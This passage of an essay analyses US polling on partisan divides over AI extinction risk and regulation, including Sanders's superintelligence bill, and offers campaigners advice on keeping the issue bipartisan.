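The two questions about speed came from different pollsters and were worded differently, so the gap may not have grown by 20 points in four months. But the September polls agree that Democrats are now clearly more worried about both extinction and AI in general, so both subjects divide the parties. Sanders's bill, Trump's resistance to it and the approaching midterm elections are more likely causes than the number of risks that campaign materials mention, although the polls can't prove this.

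Conservatives' concern about extinction risk fell by only one point, so they have not turned against the idea. They could still do so, since the split over climate also began mostly with Democrats becoming more worried. Campaigners should watch the level of concern among conservatives. If it starts to fall while more Republican politicians attack the issue, Republicans will have begun to reject it as well as leaving it to Democrats.

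Some other AI risks are more partisan than extinction, and some are less so. In the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats and most Republicans wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control, but Democrats cared more about environmental harm, and Republicans cared more about growth and competition with China. Cappelletti reports that the share of Americans who are very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from 41% to 53% in a year, mainly because concern grew among Democrats. So mentioning jobs in a message about extinction is unlikely to make it look like one party's cause, but mentioning environmental harms such as water use might.

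People disagree more about what to do about AI than about whether to worry about it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said there was a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. A treaty that also bound China would answer their objection better than a ban in the United States alone. Sanders tries to make this case to conservatives by recalling Ronald Reagan's negotiations with the Soviet Union.

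Past campaigns don't clearly favor either approach. Bannon and the Democrat Susan Rice signed both the single-demand Statement on Superintelligence and the 33-principle declaration. Opponents of the moratorium came from both parties and had many different reasons for opposing it. In Britain, Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence has support from several parties, while two progressives introduced the American one. The American bill also includes a pause and a new government department, so it doesn't test a narrow demand on its own, but Republicans probably care more about who sponsored it than how many measures it contains.

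Voters don't yet consistently prefer either American party on AI. In a national poll in March 2026, 20% of voters thought Republicans handled AI better and 19% chose Democrats. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage, but in that month's AP-NORC poll about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. A campaigner who wants to keep the issue from becoming identified with one party could look for a Republican sponsor before a Democrat introduces the next bill, even if that takes longer and means accepting a milder bill.
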